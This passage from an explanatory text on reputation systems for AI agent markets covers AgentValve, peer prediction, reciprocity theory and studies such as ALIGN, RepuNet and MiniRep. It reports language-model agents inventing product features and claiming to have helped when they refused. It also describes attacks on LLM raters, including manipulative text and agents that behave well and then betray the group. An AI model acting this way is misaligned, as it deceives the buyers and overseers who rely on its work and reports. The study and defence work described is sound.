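AgentValve measures capacity in money. Before the assistant pays LinguaBot 5, it needs one or more paths to LinguaBot that can carry 5 between them. A program on the Ethereum blockchain checks the paths, makes the payment and reserves 5 units of capacity along the way, so that nobody else can rely on the same trust at the same time. The assistant's feedback then decides what happens to the reservation:

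- Positive feedback releases it and creates a direct link from the assistant to LinguaBot with a capacity of 5.
- Neutral feedback releases it and changes nothing else.
- Negative feedback destroys it, so the links along the path lose that capacity for good.

At any moment, honest agents can lose to dishonest sellers at most the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. This guarantee depends on agents called TrustRoots, which provide the first links and which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so the seller gains no extra capacity by splitting the fee among many names.

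Buyers can attack too, by leaving false negative feedback to destroy honest agents' capacity. AgentValve makes this expensive because a buyer normally has to pay honest sellers before it has links it can use to attack. If paths can have at most six links, each unit a buyer pays honest sellers lets it destroy at most five units of capacity between honest agents.

### Testing AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, which they built from about six months of Ethereum payments, and on generated networks of up to 8,192 agents. With as many as 10,000 false names, the possible loss stayed within the limit. Under two simple policies, one that counted good reviews and one that added up their value, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of false names. These results confirm that the program does what the mathematics predicts, but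 they do not show how real attackers would respond.

In the experiments, the protection also blocked honest payments. The researchers tried 100 payments on the Ethereum network, and 44 were impossible under any settings because the links between buyer and seller could not carry enough. Allowing up to four paths of six links each let 41 payments through, and eight paths of ten links each let 50 through. On the largest artificial network, where every agent had six outgoing links, two paths of eight links were enough for 99 per cent of payments. A young market would therefore block many honest purchases. Repeat purchases are easier because the two parties could use a direct link, and 87 per cent of the Ethereum payments followed an earlier one between the same parties. Approving a repeat payment this way would cost between 4 and 21 cents.

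If a buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as neutral and releases the capacity. But a faulty contract translation may be discovered only after the deadline, so a bad translator could use the same capacity to cheat again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to a single moment, not to losses over time. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to discover faults, but it would also let a malicious buyer tie up capacity for longer by paying and leaving no feedback.

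### Why agents lie or stay silent

All these methods need ratings, and agents often have reasons not to give honest ones. A translator can win business by reporting that a competitor does bad work, and two partners can gain by praising each other. A buyer may hesitate to criticise a seller that can rate it in return. A buyer may even hide a good experience, because a translator that everybody recommends could become busy or raise its prices.

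It is often easiest not to leave a rating, because writing one takes effort, or computing power in the case of a software agent, and the benefit goes to other buyers. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that eBay buyers in 1999 rated only about half their purchases, and that fewer than 1 per cent of those ratings were negative. Automatic ratings, like those in Cairn, remove the effort, but an operator with a motive to lie can still program its agent to rate dishonestly.

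### Paying for honest ratings

A market relies on buyers' ratings because it can't judge the sellers itself, so it also can't check which ratings are accurate and pay for those. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction as a way around this. The market uses one buyer's rating to predict another buyer's rating of the same seller, and pays the first buyer according to how accurate the prediction was.

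Suppose half of all translators are right 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time. A buyer that receives a correct translation has probably found a good translator. The chance that the next buyer will also receive a correct one is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

After a faulty translation, the chance is 0.32. When the first buyer submits its rating, the market turns it into one of these two forecasts, q. It then pays the buyer

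1 − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if the second buyer reports a correct translation and 0 if it reports a faulty one. This formula pays the most on average when the forecast matches the true probability. If the second buyer is honest, the first buyer can expect the following:

| What the first buyer does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Checks the translation and reports honestly | 0.78 |
| Reports without checking | 0.72 |
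| Checks the translation and reports the opposite | 0.65 |

A buyer who reports honestly earns 0.13 more than one who lies and 0.06 more than one who guesses. If checking a translation costs the buyer 1, the market can multiply all payments by 20 to make checking worthwhile.

The weakness is that buyers can coordinate their reports. If everybody always reports a correct translation, each earns 1 − 0.32², or 0.90, more than they would earn by reporting honestly. Later designs, beginning with one by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, reward two raters for agreeing about the same job and deduct a payment if they also agree about unrelated jobs, so raters who all praise every job earn nothing.

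Peer prediction also needs raters that form their opinions independently. An operator that controls two identities can make their ratings agree. If honest agents run on the same base model, the market may also pay them for repeating a shared error. Pairing raters with different operators and base models would reduce both problems, provided the market could identify each rater's operator and model.

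### Penalising sellers when complaints are unreliable

A market can also design its penalties on the assumption that some reports are wrong. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that write product listings. In competitive simulations, these agents invented product features even when instructed to be honest. Rewording the instructions made no reliable difference across the four models tested.

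The simulated market could not check the features and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. It calculated the drop in a seller's reputation as

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ was about 0.075, so a seller with complaints from 5 per cent of its buyers lost nothing. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as one with a reputation of 0. Yang and colleagues assumed that buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller, so each complaint against one should count for more.

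Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under the other penalties tested, which had no threshold. The rule also left buyers better off than any of the alternatives did, mainly because sellers with many complaints lost business.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when a program responded to a fall in their reputation by adding a note to their prompts with instructions to reconsider what might have caused the drop. For the two models that had invented the most features, the share of invented features was then about 60 percentage points lower than for sellers that faced no penalty and received an unrelated note. For the other two models, it was 17 and 34 points lower. Explaining the penalty in every prompt worked much less well, and about half the added features were still invented.

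Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, because sellers that lost nothing by lying kept lying. But the incentive had little effect until the note drew the model's attention to it. In an open market, the seller's operator controls the prompt, and an operator that profits from invented features has little reason to add the note, though the market can still direct buyers to other sellers.

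The false complaints in these simulations were also honest mistakes. A competitor with enough false names could push complaints against an honest seller above the threshold, and the rule would then punish the most trusted sellers hardest.

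## Choosing partners so that cooperation pays

Suppose translation agents check one another's drafts for free. Each check uses 1 unit of the checker's computing time and saves the other agent 3 units in corrections. If every agent checks as many drafts as it submits, each gains 2 units per draft. But an agent that submits drafts and never checks any gains 3 units per draft, so each agent does better by refusing to check. If all of them refuse, none gains anything.

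Game theorists call this a donation game. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. Here b = 3 and c = 1. If the same two agents keep meeting, each can help as long as the other does, which is direct reciprocity. In a large network they may never meet again, so the donor's return has to come from another agent. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, and it requires a record of who helped whom.

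### When a record makes helping worthwhile

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple record called the image score. It rises by one when an agent helps and falls by one when it refuses, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which this strategy withstands agents that never help:

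qb > c,

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. An agent that refuses to help saves c. The next time it needs help, it loses b if the donor knows about the refusal, so its average loss is qb. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be more than one third. If half of all donors know the score, refusing saves 1 and costs 1.5. If only a fifth know it, refusing costs 0.6 and is worth it. Vallinder and Hughes point out that people are less likely to know a stranger's reputation in large or sparse networks, and the same should apply to agents without a registry or witnesses.

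The return also comes later than the cost. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analysed a game in which agents alternate between donor and recipient, never meet the same partner twice and can see everything that everyone has done. If γ is the discount factor, an agent that always helps, in a community that does the same, can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

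If a single refusal ends all future help, an agent that refuses gets 0 from then on. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing whenever γ is at least c/b, or one third in this example. Helping is worth 8.9 when γ = 0.9 and −0.4 when γ = 0.2. If donors know a partner's record only with probability q, and help when they don't know it, the two conditions combine into γqb ≥ c. With γ = 0.9, donors need to know the record at least 37 per cent of the time.

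Cooperation also needs an uncertain end point. If agents know which round is the last, their best choice in that round is to refuse, because they have no future help to lose. Since everyone will refuse in the last round whatever happens, nobody has a reason to help in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, even with complete public records. An agent that its operator creates for one project and then deletes has a known end point, but the operator usually doesn't, which is another reason to keep a record for the operator as well as for the agent.

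Zhu and colleagues also showed that gossip can replace complete records. If recipients truthfully report what donors did, cooperation is possible at the same discount factor. But universal refusal also remains stable, because no agent gains by being the first to help when nobody responds to reports. In the proof, recipients neither gain nor lose by reporting honestly, so a small advantage from discrediting a competitor would be enough to make lying the better choice.

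### Why image scoring fails

Under image scoring, refusing to help a cheat lowers an agent's score as much as refusing to help an honest agent. An agent that refuses the cheat saves 1 but loses help worth 3q. So any q high enough to deter cheating also makes agents help known cheats to protect their own scores.

Agents that help everyone can then spread. Vallinder and Hughes explain that these agents earn exactly as much as agents that check scores, as long as there are no cheats. Once most agents help everyone, an agent that never helps can collect 3 from each of them without losing anything, and cooperation breaks down. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein in 2001 and to Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd in 2003.

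Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa fixed the problem by making an agent's standing depend on whom it helped or refused to help. They compared all the rules of this type that label agents either good or bad, and found eight that keep cooperation stable. These are now called the "leading eight". The table compares two of these rules with a version of image scoring that uses the same two labels.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
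|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

All eight rules treat donors that meet a good agent the same way, and all let a good donor refuse a bad agent without losing its good standing. They differ in how they treat a good donor that helps a bad agent, a bad donor that helps a bad agent, and a bad donor that refuses a bad agent. Each of these three cases has two possible verdicts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

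Under any of these rules, a good donor that refuses a cheat saves 1 and loses nothing, so checking a partner's standing is worthwhile. The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossip lacks this protection. Recipients report every refusal in the same way, so an honest donor that refuses a known cheat gets a bad record and would do better to help. Reporting justified refusals as good would fix this.

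The leading eight need more information than image scoring does, because whoever judges a refusal must know the recipient's standing at the time. Observers must also agree on that standing. Suppose B considers E a cheat and C does not. If A refuses to help E, B sees a justified refusal and C sees a selfish one, so they disagree about A too. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the eight rules stop being stable when agents form private opinions and sometimes misjudge what they see. A shared registry could prevent such disagreements by publishing one standing for each agent.

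Paid markets avoid part of the problem because buyers aren't normally rated on jobs they decline to give, so the assistant can stay away from a bad translator without harming its own reputation. The problem is more serious in networks where agents answer one another's queries for free, because a cheat that gets no answer can report the refusal to others.

Even when a rule rewards agents for telling good partners from bad, they may not learn to do so. Lin and colleagues placed one learning agent in a population that already followed Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Four existing learning methods produced agents that treated every partner alike. Learning to distinguish partners is hard because an agent's action affects its earnings only after others have judged it and changed their own behaviour. An agent using the researchers' own method, which builds a model of these reactions, earned 99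 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought.

### Fixed networks

The models above assign partners at random. In a fixed network, helping can spread without any records, because helpers tend to end up next to other helpers. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Christoph Hauert, Erez Lieberman and Nowak found that this happens when

b/c > k,

where k is the number of links each agent has. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent can have only two neighbours, as in a ring. If each translator in a network of thousands checked drafts for 19 neighbours, a check would have to be worth more than 19 times its cost.

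In their model, an agent helps either all its neighbours or none of them. Occasionally, a random agent drops out, and its neighbours compete to replace it with a copy of themselves. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to win. On average, a helper in this competition has one more helping neighbour than a non-helper does. That extra neighbour adds b to the helper's payoff, while helping k neighbours reduces it by kc.

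The rule assumes that every agent has the same number of links, that the network is much larger than k, and that payoffs only slightly affect which strategy spreads. It also depends on the order of events, because if a successful agent first copies itself and the copy then replaces a random neighbour, helpers have no advantage at any ratio of b to c. Among software agents, the closest equivalent to this copying would be operators adopting the settings of more profitable neighbours, and nobody knows whether they do this in the way the rule requires. Agents that can contact hundreds of others also have much larger neighbourhoods than those in which the rule favours helping.

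### Dropping bad partners

An agent that can leave its partners can defend itself more simply, by dropping anyone who doesn't help. Suppose two agents that help each other gain 2 each per round, while a cheat gains 3 from a new partner but is then dropped and has to find another. If the search takes no time, the cheat earns 3 per round and does better than the helpers. If the search takes one round, the cheat averages 1.5 per round and does worse. In general, dropping partners deters cheating if finding a new one takes longer than c/(b − c) rounds, where b is what an agent gains from being helped and c is what it loses by helping. Here b is 3 and c is 1, so the search must take more than half a round.

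This is a problem for open networks of agents, where a directory can supply a new partner within seconds. An agent that drops a cheat protects itself but hardly punishes the cheat, unless the cheat's next partner can find out what happened. Agents therefore depend more on shared records when they can find one another faster.

In other models, agents change both their strategies and their links. In a 2006 model by Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts, agents could replace links to partners that exploited them. Cooperation prevailed when agents changed links quickly enough relative to how often they changed strategies.

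David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis tested this in 2011 with 785 people, recruited online and placed in networks. In each round, participants could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. In some groups the links were fixed, and in others the researchers reshuffled them at random. In the remaining groups, participants could make or break links between rounds, for either 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs.

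Cooperation declined in the fixed groups, the reshuffled groups and the groups that could reconsider 10 per cent of pairs. It stayed high only in the groups that could reconsider 30 per cent, where participants mostly cut links to people who had not cooperated and formed links with people who had. Before each decision about a link, they saw what the other person had done in the last round. The experiment therefore combined partner choice with a one-round reputation, which participants could not shed by returning under a new name.

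### How much to favour better agents

In a market for translations, good work is rewarded with more jobs, so whether quality pays depends on how buyers choose. Suppose there are many translators, and buyers choose among them in proportion to their scores. A translator with a score of 0.9 earns a profit of 2 per job. If it cuts corners and its score falls to 0.6, it loses a third of its jobs, so it comes out ahead only if its profit per job rises above 3.

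If buyers choose in proportion to the square of the score, the same translator loses 56 per cent of its jobs and would need a profit of more than 4.5 per job to gain by cutting corners. A minimum score of 0.8 would leave it with no jobs, but a hard threshold also cuts off the new ratings that buyers learn from, as happened in Cairn's simulations. Using the square of the score is a reasonable compromise for cheap jobs. For a contract on which the assistant could lose 40, it should still require a score of at least 0.8.

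### Twelve agents over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether language models develop indirect reciprocity without a scoring rule. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each. In each round, a donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated between roles and never met the same partner twice. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient of that gift had given in the turn before, and so on for up to three rounds.

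After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The models behaved very differently under the same rules. In each model's best run, the average share that agents gave away grew by 4.35 per cent per generation with Claude and 1.23 per cent with Gemini, but shrank by 1.65 per cent with GPT-4o. Among the strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print, a first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40 per cent and a tenth-generation one 62 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent.

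Claude produced cooperative communities in only three of its five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes write that it did so "reliably". In the three successful runs, agents gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. The researchers suspect that cooperation develops only above a minimum level of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, but they show that the same model can produce either result under the same rules.

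When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, without information about earlier partners, cooperation increased less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This fits the theory of the leading eight, in which judging a refusal requires knowing about the agent who was refused. Vallinder and Hughes mention the simpler possibility that donors learn more from a longer record about how generous the whole group is.

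In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to take twice as many from them. Claude agents did this in only 0.06 per cent of encounters and became richer on average, while Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent and became much poorer. The option to punish therefore helps only if agents use it sparingly.

The agents did not know how many rounds they would play, so they couldn't reason back from the last one. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers tried few prompts. The models are long out of date, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Vallinder and Hughes add that cooperation isn't always desirable, since the agents of competing firms might cooperate to keep prices high.

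### Gossip among eight models

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip with a system called ALIGN. After each donation decision, the recipient posts a message about the donor that every agent can read, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. In the main experiment, nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 over 36 rounds, and each agent was the donor about four times. The researchers ran each version five times.

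They compared four chat models, which answer directly, with four they class as reasoning models, which are meant to work through a problem first. In the open-ended version, they told agents that the game would continue indefinitely but stopped it after 36 rounds. The discount factor was normally 0.99, far above the minimum of 0.2 that cooperation requires in this game. The table shows how often donors helped.

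| Model | No gossip, open-ended | Gossip, open-ended | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, open-ended, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
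| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Game theory predicts that self-interested agents will never help in the first, third and fourth versions. In the second, both cooperation and universal refusal are stable. The study's strongest result is that gossip raised cooperation for all eight models in the second version.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. The evidence supports this as a tendency with exceptions. GPT-4o Mini helped almost regardless of the incentives once there was gossip, but two of the four chat models never helped when they knew which round was last. Kimi-K2 still helped about half the time when future payoffs counted for very little. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the clearest comparison because the same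 model ran with and without its reasoning mode. With a discount factor of 0.1, it helped in 27 per cent of cases without reasoning and never with it.

Both tendencies cause problems for a reputation system. A model that helps everyone also helps cheats, as do the indiscriminate helpers that undermine image scoring. A model that follows incentives may earn an excellent record while it expects more business, then cheat on its last job, which the record would not predict.

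### How far ALIGN's results depend on its set-up

The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and stated the discount factor. In the main experiments, they also explained how to look for an equilibrium, including how to reason backward from the last round. The reasoning models may therefore have been following these instructions when they refused to help, and agents with a different prompt might act differently.

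Zhu and colleagues removed the explanation of equilibria in the open-ended game and concluded that this made no significant difference overall, although the effect varied by model. Cooperation fell from 73 to 46 per cent with Kimi-K2 and from 94 to 58 per cent with LLaMA 4 Maverick, but rose from 60 to 91 per cent with Gemini. When the researchers instead removed a step in which agents reflect on their experience, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping altogether. Some averages are very uncertain because there were only five runs of nine agents; Qwen3's 69 per cent, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

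The wording of the gossip mattered too. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0, without an agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation dropped from 98 to 20 per cent. Most models cooperated much more when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval. A new network of agents would therefore benefit from specifying what each rating means, as Cairn does with its rubric.

Results also varied by game. In a ten-round game where five agents took part and both partners decided at the same time whether to help, LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17 per cent of the time with gossip, although DeepSeek's reasoning mode still reached 100 per cent. In a game where one agent invests with another, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

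ALIGN's simulated market is closer to hiring a translator. Six sellers chose between high quality, which cost them 1, and low quality. Six buyers chose between a customised product at a price of 3, a standard one at a price of 1, and no purchase. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, public reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent. With GPT-4o Mini, high quality rose only from 0 to 13 per cent, and buyers were about as well off as without reviews. GPT-4o Mini had helped most readily in the donation game, but as a seller it was one of the models least responsive to reviews.

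### Defectors and false gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN by adding an agent that never helped and posted no messages. The others helped it less and less as they met it and read one another's complaints. In a second test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two on average. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted claims that didn't match.

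Two colluding agents are a mild threat compared with the hundreds an operator could create. The agents also kept their names throughout, so a cheater could not escape its record. In a small group, agents can read every message and soon meet everyone, but a buyer in a large market will have no direct experience with most of the agents it reads about.

Some of the false gossip came from ordinary agents. For example, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor for refusing when the donor had helped. Agents kept cooperating in the main experiments despite some such false gossip.

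It was less robust when donors could also describe their own actions, truthfully or not. DeepSeek's reasoning mode always helped and always told the truth. But Qwen3's cooperation fell from 69 per cent to 0, Kimi-K2's from 73 to 22 and LLaMA 4 Maverick's from 94 to 15. Donors running on these models often refused to help and then claimed they had. Markets that let sellers post their own accounts of a job should therefore keep those accounts separate from buyers' ratings.

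### Gossip that changes the network

RepuNet, which Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, developed, combines gossip with the freedom to drop partners. Each agent keeps a description of every peer it knows about, such as "too self-centered", along with a number from −1 to 1. It keeps a similar record of how it believes others see it. After an encounter, the language model does the following:

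1. It updates both records, taking the earlier ones into account.
2. It decides whether to keep or form a link to the partner for future encounters.
3. It decides whether to tell another agent about the partner's behaviour.
4. If it does, the listener updates its own record of that partner and may cut an existing link.

An agent that hears gossip can't form a link to an agent it has never met, so gossip can end relationships but not start them. The scores have no formula, and prompts guide every decision.

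Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a resource-sharing game, an investment game, and a prisoner's dilemma, where both partners decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Without RepuNet, cooperation broke down in all three. With it, cooperation lasted, agents with good reputations formed tight clusters, and exploitative agents became isolated. Removing any part of the system reduced cooperation. They used similar prompts in all three games and take this as a sign that the results don't depend on one particular wording.

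Zhu and colleagues object that the RepuNet experiments started with some altruistic agents. If so, the experiments show that reputation can protect existing cooperation, but not that it gives self-interested agents a reason to start cooperating. The agents also preferred to pass on good news about others, which is a concern for markets because buyers mainly need warnings. A market that relies on voluntary gossip could end up with too few complaints, so it would be safer to ask for a report after every job.

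### Knowing the saboteur without reaching agreement

In the donation game, a donor can respond to a bad record simply by refusing to give. The right response is less obvious in other situations, such as the negotiations that Sarker and colleagues studied, where one of five agents secretly tries to prevent any deal. The honest agents can't replace the saboteur, so they have to work out how its presence should change their own votes.

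In each game, the agents negotiated over a project with five open issues and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds, so the four honest agents could pass one without the saboteur. Every game had at least seven deals that all four could accept. The same agents played 20 games in a row, and only their trust scores carried over. Sarker and colleagues repeated the series ten times and focused on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

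In the main version of the experiment, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. But the scores alone did not significantly increase either model's share of games that ended in agreement. The table shows Grok's results in a second version, in which one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer that held out for more than its minimum.

| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
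|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores | 35.5% |
| The same Beta scores, with advice on using them | 66.0% |
| Beta scores formed and used with advice | 68.5% |
| Random scores, with the same advice | 55.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with the same advice | 49.0% |

The third row isolates the effect of advice. Sarker and colleagues gave the scores that agents had formed without advice to agents that received advice. Agreement rose by 30.5 percentage points, almost as much as when the agents had advice from the start. So the scores were already good enough, but the agents needed advice to act on them. Advice with random or identical scores brought no statistically clear improvement over having no scores.

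In the version with two hard bargainers, about 90 per cent of the failed games between Gemini agents with scores included a deal that suited every honest agent but failed because one hard bargainer voted against it alongside the saboteur. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but in only 0.8 per cent of such cases it recognised that its own vote would decide the result because the saboteur was certain to vote no. Some agents instead voted against a deal because they expected the saboteur to block it anyway.

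Advice helped Grok much more than Gemini, which often disregarded its scores when it voted. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that already agree easily, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini in their reasoning modes reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games without any scores, which left almost no room for improvement. An operator whose agents struggle to agree could have a program count the votes and tell each honest agent when its vote will decide the outcome, so that the model doesn't have to work this out from a trust score.

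## Testing a reputation system against manipulation

A reputation system that works well with honest raters can still fail once an operator tries to manipulate it. A good audit checks the system's records for signs of manipulation and also runs attacks on a test copy. It needs both because the records show only what attackers have already tried, and the auditor may not think of every attack to test.

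### Attacks and the traces they leave

The table lists five common attacks on a market for translation agents. Each leaves a trace that an auditor can measure, though the trace can also have an innocent cause.

| Attack | Trace in the data | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion: an operator praises its own agent through other accounts | The agent's score drops when the auditor removes ratings from accounts linked to the operator | The operator's other agents are real customers |
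| Slander: an operator criticises its competitors | A rater's scores are far below everyone else's, but only for its operator's competitors | The rater gave those agents harder jobs |
| Collusion: several operators praise one another's agents | Members of a group rate one another more often and more highly than outsiders rate them | The members are regular business partners |
| Good conduct followed by betrayal | The success rate falls after a certain date, or on the most valuable jobs | A model update went wrong |
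| Text that manipulates a language-model rater | The rating changes when the auditor removes everything except the translation | The removed text contained a useful explanation |

To detect slander, the auditor should compare each rater's scores with the scores other raters gave the same agents. Suppose a buyer's ratings are close to the average for 30 translators but 0.6 below it for the four that compete with its operator's own agent. A strict buyer would rate all 34 low, so strictness does not explain the pattern.

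An agent can betray its clients without lowering its average score much. A translator that gets 40 menus right and then only three of five contracts has a Beta score of 44/47, or 0.94. Its score for contracts alone is 4/7, or 0.57. The auditor should therefore calculate success rates separately for recent jobs and for valuable ones.

To test a language-model rater, the auditor can have it judge each job twice, once with everything the agent delivered and once with the translation alone. This comparison misses manipulative text inside the translation, so the auditor also needs some translations that human experts have already assessed.

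### Staging attacks on a group debate

*MiniRep*, a September 2026 paper from researchers at Tsinghua University, shows what a staged attack on a group debate involves. In these debates, several agents answer the same question and may revise their answers after reading one another's, and then a program combines the results. The program can give more weight to agents with better records, but agents can earn a good record and then use their extra weight to betray the group. If three agents with a weight of 5 each agree on a wrong answer, they outvote seven honest agents with a weight of 2 each, by 15 to 14.

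The researchers tested seven attacks:

1. The dishonest agents all submit the same wrong answer, chosen at random.
2. They search for the wrong answer that will do the most damage.
3. They submit different responses that support the same wrong conclusion.
4. They behave well for 30 tasks and then attack on every task.
5. They behave well for 30 tasks, and then only some of them attack at a time.
6. An agent changes one arithmetic operation in an otherwise honest answer.
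7. An agent changes one number or boundary in an otherwise honest answer, such as "less than" to "at most".

The list does not include slander, because the agents in these tests do not rate one another.

MiniRep defends against manipulation by checking each new answer before counting it. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a program measures how well it agrees with answers from other base models. A separate detector looks for suspicious behaviour, including wording that tells the reader to ignore its instructions or falsely claims that other agents agree. Even an agent with an excellent record therefore loses influence as soon as it submits a suspicious answer. A drop in quality also changes the estimate of an agent's recent quality almost four times as much as an equal improvement does.

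MiniRep also limits the influence of agents that share a base model. If a group has m such agents and the most trusted of them has weight w, the group's total weight cannot exceed

w × [1 + 0.15(√m − 1)].

Three equally trusted agents thus count as 1.11 agents, ten as 1.32 and a hundred as 2.35.

### MiniRep's results

Each test used ten agents, three of them dishonest, and 100 tasks. The researchers varied the mix of base models, the choice of dishonest agents and the attack, which gave 112 combinations for each set of tasks. The table shows the average share of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

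| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% |
| Beta scores | 55.25% | 54.37% |
| Simple majority | 59.25% | 43.75% |
| EigenTrust | 56.00% | 42.01% |

MiniRep was the most accurate method both with and without attacks, and it beat every competitor in 84 of the 112 combinations. But the attacks lowered its accuracy by 4.80 percentage points on average, compared with only 0.88 for Beta scores, so its lead over Beta scores was smaller under attack. Much of its advantage on MATH seems to come from checking the answers, which helps even when all the agents are honest. The other methods received the same quality estimates only after each task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of MiniRep's reputation records. EigenTrust also ran without pre-trusted peers or ratings between agents.

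MiniRep's advantage was smaller on other tasks. On programming problems, it scored 78.15 per cent under attack, compared with 77.92 for EigenTrust. When all the agents used weaker models, Beta scores did slightly better than MiniRep on MATH, at 36.04 per cent against 35.71.

One programming test shows why an auditor should compare methods both with and without an attack. In the attack, the dishonest agents ran on the better models and behaved well for the first 30 tasks. Simple majority voting solved 83 of 100 problems without the attack, more than any other method, but only 45 with it. MiniRep solved 79 without the attack and 81 with it. Majority voting may be especially weak here because honest agents can write correct programs in different ways, while dishonest agents can all submit an identical wrong one.

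The detector was poor at finding dishonest agents. On MATH, it flagged about 35 per cent of the manipulated answers and 9 to 10 per cent of the others. On programming problems, it flagged only about a tenth of the manipulated answers. Permanently excluding dishonest agents from a market would require stronger evidence than these flags.

The tests also made the defender's job easier than it would be in an open market. Agents kept their names, and the system knew which of them shared a base model. The detector could flag at most three of the ten agents for suspicious answers, and exactly three were dishonest. The agents did not debate, so dishonest ones could not persuade others to change their answers. The tests did not include attackers who knew how the detector worked and designed their answers to avoid it.

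### Raters that share a base model

MiniRep relies on a registry that lists which agents share a model. This is reasonable inside one company, but in an open market an operator could register ten copies of one model as ten different models. Under MiniRep's formula, their combined weight could then rise from that of 1.32 agents to that of ten.

If ten agents built on the same model all approve a faulty translation, a buyer may count their ratings as ten independent opinions, even though the agents all made the same mistake. This can happen even when the agents have different operators and none intends to deceive. Agents built on different models can also share errors, as Hossain and colleagues found with language-model judges.

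An auditor can measure this without knowing the models. The raters judge a set of translations whose quality experts have established, and the auditor calculates how strongly their errors correlate. If n raters are equally accurate and the average correlation between two raters' errors is ρ, their combined judgement is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters count as 3.6, and a thousand count as just under five. Adding more raters of the same kind therefore soon stops helping, and the auditor should report this effective number next to the number of ratings.

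### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004 offers a chance to audit a live system. It is a draft standard from 2025 that lets agents with different operators find and assess one another through public records on a blockchain. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and records which account owns it. The entry can link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services.
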